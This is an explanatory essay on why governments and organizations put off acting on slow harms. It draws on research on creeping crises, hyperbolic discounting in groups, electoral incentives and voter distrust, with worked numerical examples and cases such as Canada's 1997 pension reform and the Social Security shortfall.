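A slow harm lacks most of the features in Birkland's definition. It isn't sudden, it may not be concentrated in one area, and experts usually know about it long before the public does. But it can still get onto the agenda without a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues point out that new diseases usually get there through rising case counts, and that when the counts rise quickly, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the effect is much like that of a disaster. They concluded that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the US news media without meeting the classic definition of a focusing event. This route may work less well for slower harms, because it depends on someone keeping count and on the counts rising quickly, as they can in an epidemic, where cases can multiply within weeks.

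### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a "creeping crisis" as a threat to important values or essential systems that develops over time and space. Smaller incidents foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and authorities deal with it inadequately. One of the paper's examples is antibiotic resistance, which builds up over many years through overprescription and appears in scattered hospital outbreaks of resistant bacteria.

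Each outbreak can look like a local problem with a local solution. A hospital disinfects its wards, the infections stop and people lose interest, while doctors elsewhere go on overprescribing antibiotics. Boin and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which treating a symptom successfully takes attention away from its cause.

Sometimes institutions act on a slow harm only after an event that has little to do with the size of the harm. AIDS had been killing people in the United States for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. According to the researchers, the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after his death. Dutch experts had long warned about organised crime, but politicians did not make it a priority until September 2019, when Derk Wiersum, the lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, was murdered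 outside his Amsterdam home. Experts learned little from either death that they didn't already know, and the timing of the response depended heavily on who had died.

Politicians also have a reason not to act on a creeping crisis even when they know about it. If they act on a problem that experts have warned about for a decade, they may face embarrassing questions about why the government did not act sooner. After a sudden disaster, officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and DeLeo and colleagues list such claims among the things that make an event more influential.

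A society may also recognise the harm and decide to live with it because many people depend on its cause. Boin and colleagues mention cheap antibiotics and cars that emit carbon dioxide. In such cases, a focusing event might only prompt another round of treating symptoms.

The evidence is mostly illustrative examples. Inadequate action is part of the definition of a creeping crisis, so a slow threat that authorities dealt with promptly would not count as one. The examples therefore can't show how often slowness leads to neglect. The researchers offered their paper as a starting point and listed successful management of creeping crises among the questions for later work. Their definition also requires earlier incidents. A harm that produced none would be even less likely to attract attention, unless someone measured it and kept publishing the results.

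### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for clear evidence can make a harm harder to control, because people may build their lives around whatever is causing it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could control it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the harmful effects are clear, control is expensive and slow. His example was the car, whose most serious problem, a British royal commission thought in the early 20th century, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time the larger problems were obvious, people had built suburbs, businesses and daily routines around driving.

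The dilemma seems to leave only a choice between acting blindly and acting too late. Collingridge thought institutions could soften it by favouring decisions that are easy to reverse and actively looking for signs of error.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new pesticide does serious harm. If it does, and the regulator waits until the harm is obvious, the loss will be 100. A ban now would certainly cost farmers 30. The expected loss from waiting is 20, so a ban looks unjustified. But the regulator could also issue a five-year licence and pay 5 for monitoring. If the monitoring reveals any harm early enough to hold the loss to 40, the expected loss falls to 5 + 0.2 × 40, or 13. The licence is better than either a ban or waiting, even though the regulator has no new information when it issues the licence.

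The calculation depends on the regulator detecting the harm in time. If the pesticide causes damage only after twenty years, the regulator will find nothing at the five-year review and will probably renew the licence. The expected loss is then 25, which is worse than not bothering. The regulator would need to measure something that changes sooner, such as the build-up of pesticide in the soil. The licence must also remain easy to withdraw in practice. After five years, farmers may have sold their old equipment, and the manufacturer will have a profitable product to defend.

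## Hyperbolic discounting in organizations

A government or company may notice a slow harm, agree that preventing it is worth the money, and still put the work off every year. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this because it is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones, which can make a planner abandon its plans without learning anything new. Exponential discounting cannot explain it, because a planner with a constant discount rate keeps to its plans unless something else changes.

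### The two formulas

In the hyperbolic form, a loss L that arrives in t years has

value today = L / (1 + kt)

where a higher k means a more impatient planner. Take the earlier plan to pay 50 in year 10 to avert a loss of 100 in year 30. At k = 0.08, the payment counts for about 28 today and the loss for about 29, so the plan looks just worthwhile. In year 10, the payment counts for the full 50, while the loss is still 20 years away and counts for about 38. The planner drops the plan, although the cost and the loss are the same as before.

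The quasi-hyperbolic form puts all the extra impatience into the step from now to later. Anything that happens now has a weight of 1, and anything that happens t years from now has a weight of

β × δ^t

Here δ, a number slightly below 1, discounts the future at a constant rate, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures present bias. When β is 1, there is no present bias and the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

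Harstad (2015) traces the origins of both ideas in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*. In the mid-1950s, Robert Strotz explained why people are likely to revise their plans as time passes, and concluded that they should look for the best plan they would actually follow. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the β and δ formula in 1968 to describe a generation that cares about later generations, but less than about itself. David Laibson adopted it in 1997 as a simple approximation to the hyperbolic curve. Economists were therefore using the formula for successive generations almost thirty years before it became a standard model of individual self-control.

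Hyperbolic discounting can give the distant future far more weight than exponential discounting does, although people often take it to mean neglect of the distant future. At k = 0.1, a hyperbolic planner discounts a loss one year away by 9%, the same as an exponential planner with a discount rate of 10%. If a loss of 100 is a century away, the hyperbolic planner values it at about 9 and the exponential planner at less than 0.01.

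Hyperbolic planners typically err by postponing. Harstad gives the example of politicians who want low emissions in 10 or 20 years because they care about the climate in 100 or 200 years. After those 10 or 20 years, they prioritize what is then the present and postpone the emissions cuts again.

### How a planner keeps postponing

Suppose an agency can pay 10 now to avoid a harm of 45 in year 30. Each year of delay reduces the harm it can avoid by 1, and it must act before year 30. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.97, its two immediate options are worth

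act now = 0.6 × 0.97^30 × 45 − 10 ≈ 0.8

act next year = 0.6 × 0.97^30 × 44 − 0.6 × 0.97 × 10 ≈ 4.8

In today's terms, waiting a year lowers the benefit by only about 0.2 but lowers the cost from 10 to 5.8. A naive planner, which believes it will keep to its plan, therefore decides to act next year. A year later, acting is worth about 0.9 and waiting another year about 4.8, so it waits again. With β = 1, acting now would be worth about 8.0 and waiting about 7.9, so the agency would act at once.

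Up to year 26, the naive planner prefers acting to doing nothing, but always prefers to wait another year. By year 27, acting would prevent a harm of only 18, which is too little to justify paying 10 immediately. So the planner never acts, even though it never planned to let the harm happen.

A planner that foresees its own delay works backwards. It knows that it will refuse to act from year 27 onwards, so it will act in year 26, its last chance. In every earlier year, it prefers waiting until year 26 to acting immediately. It ends up avoiding a harm of 19, less than half of what it could have avoided at the start. In year 0, it values acting in year 26 at about 1.9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2.9 for a commitment device that made it act next year.

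Foresight helps more when delay sharply reduces the harm that can still be avoided. If each year of delay reduced the avoidable harm by 3, the planner would foresee its own refusal to act from year 2 onwards. It would therefore act in year 1 and avoid a harm of 42, while a naive planner would still never act. Slow harms are difficult even for planners that understand their own weakness, because the last worthwhile chance to act can be decades away.

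### Combining patient and impatient members

An organization can be present-biased even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate this with two people who share everything and choose whatever gives them the larger total benefit. Both discount exponentially, but one keeps 50% of a benefit's value for each day of delay and the other keeps 80%. They can each have 10 today or 15 tomorrow:

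- 10 today is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the pair.
- 15 tomorrow is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5.

They take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they plan to wait for the 15. A day later, they face the original choice and take the 10 after all.

The reversal happens because the impatient person gives almost no weight to distant outcomes. The two people count equally when a benefit arrives today, but when it is ten days away, the impatient person's weight is about 0.001 and the patient person's is about 0.107, so the patient person in effect decides. If a large group has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging its members' valuations gives 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1.

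Jackson and Yariv also proved a more general result about groups whose members have different discount rates. A collective valuation that respects unanimous preferences can be consistent over time only if it follows the preferences of a single member, or of members who share a discount rate. When the group adds up its members' valuations, with or without weights, the inconsistency takes the form of present bias.

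Majority voting does not solve the problem. Suppose three council members choose between spending plans that bring these benefits, an example adapted from the paper:

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 13 |

One of the three council members cares only about year 1 and ranks the plans C, B, A. Another halves the value of a benefit for each year of delay and ranks them A, C, B. The third does not discount at all and ranks them B, A, C. Two members prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so a majority would vote to replace whichever plan the council adopts.

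Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that a group can be consistent if it does not have to judge options the same way at every date. The two people above could agree to keep discounting everything back to today's date. Tomorrow they would then weight the impatient person's benefits by 0.5 and the patient person's by 0.8, and they would still wait for the 15. They change their minds only if they return to equal weights every day.

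This objection is logically convincing, but a real organization would find it hard to meet the conditions. A board would have to keep the weights it set at the beginning, even as they gave its impatient members less and less say over the years. New members would have to accept those weights too. Most boards and legislatures give each current member an equal vote at every meeting, which seems closer to resetting the weights to equal every day.

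### The laboratory experiment

People seem to combine other people's preferences in roughly the way the theory assumes. In Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, three quarters of the participants were present-biased when they chose on behalf of a group, and one of the 60 was consistent over time.

The participants, at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three people. The researchers set each member's discount rate by using token colours in place of dates and giving each member a different exchange rate for the "later" colours. In one pair of choices, an early option was worth 105 each to an impatient member and a patient one, while a larger but later option was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. The early option had the higher total. When both options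 were delayed by one period, the early option was worth 21 and 95 and the later one 6 and 130, so the later option had the higher total. More than a third of participants switched from the early option to the later one in this pair alone.

The participants' impatience can't explain the result, because nobody had to wait for the money and their own pay did not depend on what they chose for others. Almost a third of them chose as if they cared only about the group's total payment, and most of the rest also disliked unequal payments.

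The same design limits what the experiment can show about organizations. Anyone who picks the larger total will switch in the pair above, so the experiment mainly tested whether people care about totals. The participants also decided alone, whereas a real committee bargains, remembers what it promised last year and may have members who defend the old plan.

### Parties that may lose office

Elections can make a ruling party present-biased even when everyone in it discounts exponentially. In 1990, Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini argued that parties with different spending priorities prefer to spend money while they are in office, since a rival would buy things they value less. Amador (2004), in *A Political Economy Model of Sovereign Debt Repayment*, applied the idea to government saving. A party that will probably lose power has a high short-term discount rate and doesn't want to save,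 and it expects whoever governs next to be just as impatient. Amador showed that the ruling party's saving problem is equivalent to a hyperbolic consumer's.

The link is easy to derive. Suppose a party counts a public benefit in full if it arrives while the party governs, but at only a fraction a if a rival governs. If the party has the same chance p of governing in every future term, a benefit t terms from now has a weight of

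δ^t × (p + (1 − p) × a)

This is the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β = p + (1 − p) × a. A party that has even odds of holding office and counts benefits under its rival at a fifth of their value has a β of 0.6, the same as the agency in the earlier example. *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) found that the match is exact only if being in office now does not improve a party's chance of being in office later. If it does, the extra impatience fades over several terms instead of ending after the first. In both cases, the party weighs two distant dates against each other much as an ordinary citizen would, because it is about equally likely to govern at either.

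Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, model how two present-biased parties handle a project that costs money once and then brings a benefit in every term. With four-year terms, a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.97 a year, citizens gain from any project that costs less than 8.7 times its benefit per term. The ruling party pays at once if the project costs less than 2.1 times that benefit, and neither party ever pays if it costs more than 5.6 times.

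Between 2.1 and 5.6, the ruling party wants the project done but would rather the next government do it. One party may always pay when it is in office while the other always waits, or both may decide at random. If the project is divisible, each government may complete only part of it. By contrast, a government that simply discounted the future heavily would either do the whole project now or never want it done.

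In the model, political dominance gives the stronger party more reason to pay for an expensive project, because it expects to govern while the benefits arrive, but gives the weaker party less reason to pay for even a cheap one. Furusawa and Lai mention China's rapid construction of high-speed railways as an example of what a dominant party can do, though China differs from countries with competitive elections in many other ways.

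A ruling party can also influence its successors by making it cheaper for them to act. In Harstad (2020), *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, politicians who fear losing power invest in green technology partly because it gives later politicians a reason to cut emissions. Such a party behaves like the planner that foresees its own delay, but it expects the delay to come mostly from other politicians.

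These models leave out most of what voters do. Furusawa and Lai's basic model fixes each party's chance of winning in advance. When they let voters reward a party for carrying out the project, the project generally becomes more likely to go ahead, but the range of possible outcomes stays much the same.

### Managers who leave before results arrive

A political party that loses office may return to power, but a manager who leaves a company seldom comes back. Suppose a chief executive has the same chance of leaving every year and stops caring about the company once she goes. This risk adds the same amount to her discount rate in every year, so it makes her more impatient without making her present-biased. She will invest too little for the long term, but she will keep to her plans.

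Her discount rate falls with delay if she keeps some interest in the company after she leaves, perhaps because she owns shares or cares about her reputation. The average tenure of 7.1 years mentioned earlier implies a chance of leaving of about 14% a year. If she counts results after her departure at a fifth of their value and otherwise has a δ of 0.97, she discounts a benefit by 14% for the first year of delay. Between years 30 and 31, when she will almost certainly have left, she discounts it by less than 4%.

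When one manager succeeds another, this impatience leads the company to postpone projects repeatedly. An outgoing manager may schedule an expensive safety upgrade for the year after she leaves. Her successor finds the whole cost in his first budget, expects most of the benefit to arrive after his own departure, and delays the upgrade again. He may also be under pressure from the share price. The company has now postponed the upgrade twice, although neither manager has changed their mind.

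A short time horizon is a different problem from present bias. A manager who will leave in four years and does not care what happens afterward has no reason to support planning for a harm in year 30, even if her successor would do the work. A present-biased manager would at least support a plan that started later, so asking him to approve next year's spending now could work. A manager with a short horizon would need a stake in what happens after she leaves.

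### Is "hyperbolic" only a metaphor?

Researchers have good theories of present bias in organizations but much weaker evidence from real ones. To identify present bias, they would need to see an agency set a date for action and then postpone it when the date came, without new information or an unexpected loss of money. One decision isn't enough, because it could also fit a high but constant discount rate, as the university purchases Bazerman described would, for example.

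Furusawa and Lai point to the flood defences of New Orleans, which governments left inadequate for years before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, although the public knew the city was vulnerable. They also mention the slow progress of pension reform in many countries. These cases fit their theory, but they could also be explained by governments giving the problem little weight all along or failing to agree on who should pay.

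Aguiar and Amador offer broader but indirect evidence. They compared growth between 1970 and 2004 in countries that started with an income of at most $10,000 per person, in 2000 dollars. Countries grew faster where the government's foreign assets rose relative to its foreign debts. Their model predicts this, because an impatient government pays off debt slowly, and investors stay away while they fear it will seize their capital. But the data do not show how impatient any government was or whether it had abandoned earlier plans to save.

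A sceptic could go further and say that an organization has no impulses, so "hyperbolic" is a metaphor taken from individual psychology. When office-holders change, the people who break a plan may not be the people who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggests that a person too fragmented over time to have any lasting concerns may be bound to choose inconsistently. The more puzzling case, according to the entry, is a person who does have lasting concerns and still serves them badly. An organization whose leaders share no long-term aim may resemble the fragmented person more closely.

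Behaviour that looks hyperbolic can have other causes. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) modelled borrowers whose preferences are consistent over time but who overestimate how patient they will be later. In a limiting case, they correspond to the fully naive planner in the quasi-hyperbolic model. A finance ministry that wrongly expects next year's budget to be less tight might postpone action in the same way without any present bias. Present bias is hard to measure even in individuals. In an experiment, Reddinger (2025) found far more of it when the consequences were certain.

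A ruling party that gives future benefits the weights in the quasi-hyperbolic formula will make the same choices as a person who does, whatever its reasons. The sceptic is right that what goes on inside an organization can't be inferred from the term "hyperbolic discounting". Phelps and Pollak were not describing impulses either when they applied the formula to successive generations.

Comparing an organization to a person who discounts hyperbolically can mislead people about the remedy. A person who keeps postponing can try to improve her self-control, but a city council may need longer terms, different voting rules or budgets that its successors can't easily reopen. The comparison can also lead people to assume that the earlier plan was the right one. Someone trying to quit smoking usually thinks her long-term plan is better than giving in to today's temptation, but voters may have elected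 a new government specifically to cancel its predecessor's project.

### Weitzman's declining rates

Discount rates that fall with delay do not always come from present bias. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a careful planner who is unsure about future economic conditions should use a lower rate for the distant future. Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal odds. The planner should average the present values that the two rates give, not the rates themselves:

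value today = L × (0.5 / 1.01^t + 0.5 / 1.07^t)

If a planner gives equal weight to discount rates of 1% and 7% and averages the resulting present values, the effective rate for a loss one year away is about 3.9%. For a loss a century away, it falls to about 1.7% a year, because the loss is worth almost nothing today at 7% and nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case.

The arithmetic is almost the same as in Jackson and Yariv's two-person example, except that they average over people with different discount rates, while Weitzman averages over possible states of the world. Harstad treats the two explanations as separate. Weitzman's rates apply to future consumption when its growth is uncertain, whereas hyperbolic rates describe how much a planner cares about the future as such.

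If the agency in the earlier example used Weitzman's average and expected to learn nothing more about the right rate in the next year, it would act now, because acting would be worth 9.65 and waiting 9.59. If it expected to learn the right rate within a year, it might do better to wait, because at 7% the project would not be worth its cost. That would justify waiting once for the information, but not postponing every year.

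Weitzman's planner may change its plan as it learns more about which rate was right, but it could have written that change into the plan at the start ("cancel if the rate turns out to be 7%"). A present-biased planner changes its mind only because the date has arrived. An agency using Weitzman's declining rates could still show a mild form of this inconsistency if it learned nothing from one year to the next but started again each year with the high short-term rate.

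## Elections and harms that arrive after the next vote

Preventing a slow harm usually costs voters money before the next election and benefits them long after it. If voters judge a government by how they have fared recently, the government that pays for prevention is blamed for the cost, and a later one gets any credit. Models of parties that may lose office produce a similar result, mostly without including voters. Studies of how voters actually behave only partly support this account.

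### Nordhaus's political business cycle

The economist William Nordhaus set out the best-known version of the argument in 1975. In his model, voters judge a government by recent unemployment and inflation and quickly forget earlier conditions. Stimulating the economy lowers unemployment at once, but most of the inflation comes later. A government seeking re-election therefore stimulates the economy before the vote and brings inflation down afterwards, when voters have time to forget the unemployment this causes.

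Suppose voters give the election year a weight of 1 and halve the weight for each year before it. A stimulus adds 1 point to growth in the election year and subtracts 1.5 points the year after. With elections every four years, the loss comes three years before the next vote, so its weight is 0.125. The government gains 1 at this election and loses about 0.2 at the next, even though the stimulus leaves the country worse off.

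Prevention has the opposite timing. A government that spends 1 in an election year to avoid a loss of 10 thirty years later takes a penalty of 1 at the vote and gets no reward. The voters' discount rate makes no difference, because they judge what has already happened. The government could reduce the penalty to 0.125 by spending the money in the first year of its term, but it would still get no reward.

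The evidence for Nordhaus's cycle is weak. In *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, Alberto Alesina and Nouriel Roubini looked for it in three decades of data from 18 industrial countries and generally rejected it for output and unemployment. Inflation did tend to rise right after elections, perhaps because governments had loosened monetary and fiscal policy beforehand. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* describes a single presidential term, Richard Nixon's first, as still the strongest evidence for the cycle.

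The weak evidence for Nordhaus's cycle has limited bearing on slow harms. In his model, a government has to produce a boom at the right moment, and few governments control unemployment that well. A government can neglect prevention by leaving money out of a budget, which requires no such timing. The evidence therefore leaves open whether voters punish governments for spending on the future or fail to reward them for it.

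### Disaster relief and preparedness

Disaster budgets offer a more direct test, because governments can spend money before a natural disaster or after it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared preparedness and relief spending across roughly 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Preparedness included flood control and firefighter training, and relief included payments to farmers for lost crops. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending there over the previous three years. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, national swings, and lasting differences between counties.

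Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the president's party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which a president could easily have claimed credit. Federal budgets over the period matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness.

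To estimate what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. Nationwide, a 1% increase in that spending came to about $6.7 million, and it reduced damage in the next four years by about 0.105%, or $49 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one cycle. It goes on saving money in later cycles, though less each time, because flood walls wear out and later savings are worth less today. With depreciation of 6% a year and interest of 4%, which compound to 26% and 17% over four years,

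total saving per dollar = 7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15

This figure is very uncertain: the standard error of the damage estimate alone implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones. But even at the bottom of the range, preparedness saves more than it costs, so it is hard to defend voters giving it no reward at all.

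Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but in an unusual sense. They found that spending in the year before an election earned about as many votes as spending over the previous three years, so recency explained little. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is also collective, with just 0.4% going to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters dislike paying in advance or only respond to cheques. If they only respond to cheques, a flood wall would win few votes even if it protected a town the following spring.

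Living with danger does not seem to increase support for preparedness spending. Americans in fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts are no more willing to back it than people who rarely face disasters. A disaster that draws wide attention can raise support for a while, as when Californians approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control the year after Hurricane Katrina.

A government may also be able to make preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and planned projects with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote shifted 1.9% more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because those counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February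 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the damage from that earthquake.

### Governors who cannot run again

If elections make politicians neglect the future, a governor barred from running again should behave differently. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, used this idea to study environmental spending in 48 US states from 1970 to 2000. The spending went to forests, parks, fish, game and other natural resources, and made up about 1.8% of state budgets.

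In their model, most voters ignore environmental policy when they vote, but a few care about it more than anything else, some wanting more protection and others less. A governor who hopes to win again may go against her own views to please the larger of these two groups. Once she can't run again, she follows her own views.

On average, governors in their last permitted term spent about 3% more on the environment than governors who could run again. But the direction of the difference depended on the voters. List and Sturm classed eight states as "green" because an unusually large share of their residents belonged to three big environmental organisations. Where elections were close, governors in green states spent about 20% less once they could not run again, while governors in the other 40 states spent about 9% more. The difference disappeared among governors who had won the last election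 with about 65% of the vote in green states, or 70% elsewhere.

The result for green states rests on only four states, California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon. Of the other four, Vermont, New Hampshire and Connecticut had no term limits during the period, and a court struck down the limit in Massachusetts. When the researchers classed ten or more states as green instead of eight, the fall in spending shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

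Term-limited governors also tend to have been in office longer, so experience might explain part of the difference. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) addressed this in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* by comparing governors who had served equally long, some of whom could run again. Some evidence suggests that governors' electoral incentives also affect companies. According to *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016), power plants spent less on reducing water pollution under term-limited Democratic governors, and pollution rose.

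These findings are evidence against the idea that elections always work against the environment. Facing voters again seems to make governors greener in some states and less green in others, depending on which voters they need. But the findings are little help in understanding how elections affect action on delayed harms. A new park can please hikers before the next election, so spending on it differs from spending to prevent a harm thirty years away. Many of the people such prevention would protect can't vote yet, so no governor needs to please them.

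### Impatience or distrust?

A voter who refuses to pay now for a benefit in forty years may care little about distant benefits, or she may doubt that this one will ever arrive. Suppose she isn't impatient at all, but thinks there is a 3% chance each year that politicians will cancel a promised benefit of 100 or spend the money on something else. If the benefit is due in t years, she values it today at

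100 × 0.97^t

That is about 86 for a benefit in 5 years and about 30 for one in 40. Her choices match those of a trusting voter with a discount rate of about 3%. If she put the yearly risk at 0.5%, she would value the two benefits at about 98 and 82, and the delay would matter much less.

Political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate the two explanations in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future* (2012). In 2008, they asked a sample of Americans about an invented reform of Social Security, the federal pension programme. It would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent much larger tax rises and cuts later. They randomly told some people that without the reform the crisis would come in five years, and others that it would come in forty.

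Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support for a reform was nearly 20% higher when the crisis it addressed was five years away rather than forty. But the delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government, and it mattered less when the researchers assured people that the reform would be easy to carry out. They found little evidence that people rejected the forty-year version because they were impatient or feared they would die before it paid off.

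Jacobs and Matthews did not assign trust at random, so people who trusted the government may have differed from other respondents in ways that also affected their answers. The forty-year version also seems to have required more years of payment, which made it a worse deal overall. That could explain some of the drop in support, but not why people who trusted the government hardly minded the delay.

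Impatience is also difficult to measure. Jacobs and Matthews relied partly on stand-ins such as age. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that even surveys that ask directly about patience tend to mix it up with attitudes to risk. Other evidence suggests that caring about the future matters. Alex Gazmararian studied a small sample of couples before and after they had children and found that their support for climate policy rose, according to *Time Preference, Parenthood and Policy Preferences* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The role of trust is also unsettled. In a later experiment, people choosing between packages of policies only slightly preferred early rewards, and trust made no difference to that preference.

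Stronger evidence for distrust comes from experiments that randomly varied the institution in charge. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, asked Americans whether they would support a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than if Congress would oversee them. Among conservatives, support doubled when local governments replaced Congress. The repairs and the tax were the same in every version, so impatience can't explain these differences.

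Jacobs and Matthews also tested whether rules could reassure people. Support rose when the government promised to keep the new revenue in a trust fund for a stated purpose. Putting unelected, non-partisan officials in charge of the budget did little to raise it. This is a problem for proposals to overcome short horizons by moving decisions away from politicians. Such officials may keep promises better, but voters still have to accept the cost of putting them in charge.

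A survey answer has fewer consequences than a vote, and a real campaign would include opponents. *Does Timing Matter* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an earlier version of the Social Security study, found that delay and distrust had their strongest effects when the researchers encouraged people to think about what the policy would cost them in the short term. Opponents of a reform would presumably do the same. Distrust may also matter less in Healy and Malhotra's data, where voters were judging money that the government had already spent.

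### Jacobs's conditions and the Canadian pension reform

Some elected governments do ask voters to pay now for distant benefits. Democracies vary substantially in their willingness to do so, as Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*. His earlier book, *Governing for the Long Term*, compares pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, and argues that a government will invest in the long term only if three conditions hold:

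- It is electorally safe, so it can expect to survive voters' anger about the cost.
- It expects the policy to bring long-run returns that justify the cost.
- It has the capacity to overcome the groups that would have to pay.

Canada's pension reform of the 1990s is a good test case. In 1995, the chief actuary of the Canada Pension Plan projected that its fund would run out in 2015. Contributions, then below 6% of covered pay, would have to reach about 14% by 2030. In 1997, the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions to 9.9% by 2003, trim some benefits, and set up an independent board to invest the growing reserve. They agreed to this 18 years before the fund was projected to run out, even though workers and employers would soon be paying about three quarters more than in 1996.

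The Liberal government was fairly safe because it had a large majority and two parties were competing for right-wing votes. It announced the agreement in February 1997, won an election in June with a smaller majority, and passed the law in December. It also shared the blame, because eight of the ten provinces, with premiers from several parties, had agreed to the increase.

Ministers could also expect a long-run return. Paying 9.9% early would build a reserve whose earnings could help pay later pensions, and would avoid the much higher rates in the actuary's forecast. This would work only if later governments left the reserve alone. The plan had previously lent most of its surplus to the provinces at low interest rates, but the new board was supposed to invest for the benefit of contributors. The board addressed the same worry about broken promises that Jacobs and Matthews found among Americans,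 although their later experiments suggest that an independent board may reassure ministers more than it reassures voters.

Capacity fits this case less well. The federal government controlled Parliament, but changing the plan also required the consent of two thirds of the provinces, containing two thirds of the population. British Columbia and Saskatchewan refused, but enough of the others agreed for the reform to pass. The government's capacity therefore came as much from bargaining as from the powers it already had.

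Canada meets the conditions reasonably well, but it is a weak test of Jacobs's argument because he used the case to develop it. Electoral safety is also easier to recognise after the election. If the Liberals had lost in June 1997, the same government would look reckless instead of safe. A fairer test would measure safety before the decision, as List and Sturm did with governors' previous vote shares. Their results suggest that safety frees politicians to do what they want, which may or may not include investing in the future.

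### Social Security's known deadline

The US government publishes a forecast every year of when Social Security's reserves will run out, so a lack of warning can't explain inaction. By early 1983, the main fund, which pays retirement and survivors' benefits, was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time, even though Congress had already let it borrow from the disability and hospital insurance funds. A bipartisan commission under Alan Greenspan proposed a compromise in January, and President Reagan signed a reform in April.

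The law brought forward increases in the payroll tax, delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, and taxed some of the benefits of better-off pensioners. It also raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, in steps that began only in 2000. Jacobs and Matthews, drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, observe that both Reagan and Margaret Thatcher reduced the political risk of pension cuts by putting off the deepest ones for more than a decade. Politicians are normally discouraged from acting when the benefits will come after the next vote, but in these cases delay made acting easier because much of the pain would also come after it.

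The 1983 reform kept Social Security funded well beyond that year. The combined reserves of the retirement and disability funds peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Since 2021, the programme has cost more each year than it takes in. The trustees now expect the retirement fund to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, one quarter earlier than they forecast a year ago, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026).

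If Congress does nothing, the fund's income at that point will cover 78% of its benefits, the trustees estimate in the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). More than 70 million people could face the resulting 22% cut, according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). For the fund to keep paying full benefits, its income would have to rise by about 28%.

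Congress has not passed a comparable reform since 1983. It moved payroll-tax revenue to the disability fund in 1994 and 2015, each time shortly before that fund would have run out. In 2005, President George W. Bush campaigned for private accounts within the programme, but neither chamber voted on his plan. More recently, Congress has made the shortfall larger. Large majorities in both chambers supported a law, signed by President Biden in January 2025, that raised benefits for some retired public employees. A tax law in July 2025 reduced the income tax that many pensioners pay, some of which helps fund the programme.

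Jacobs's conditions help explain this record. The expected return on an early reform is hardly in doubt, because the trustees publish the size of the shortfall every year. Safety and capacity are harder to meet, because every member of the House faces voters every two years and a reform would normally need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Since neither party can usually pass a reform alone, each can refuse the part it dislikes, whether higher taxes or lower benefits, and blame the other for the lack of agreement.

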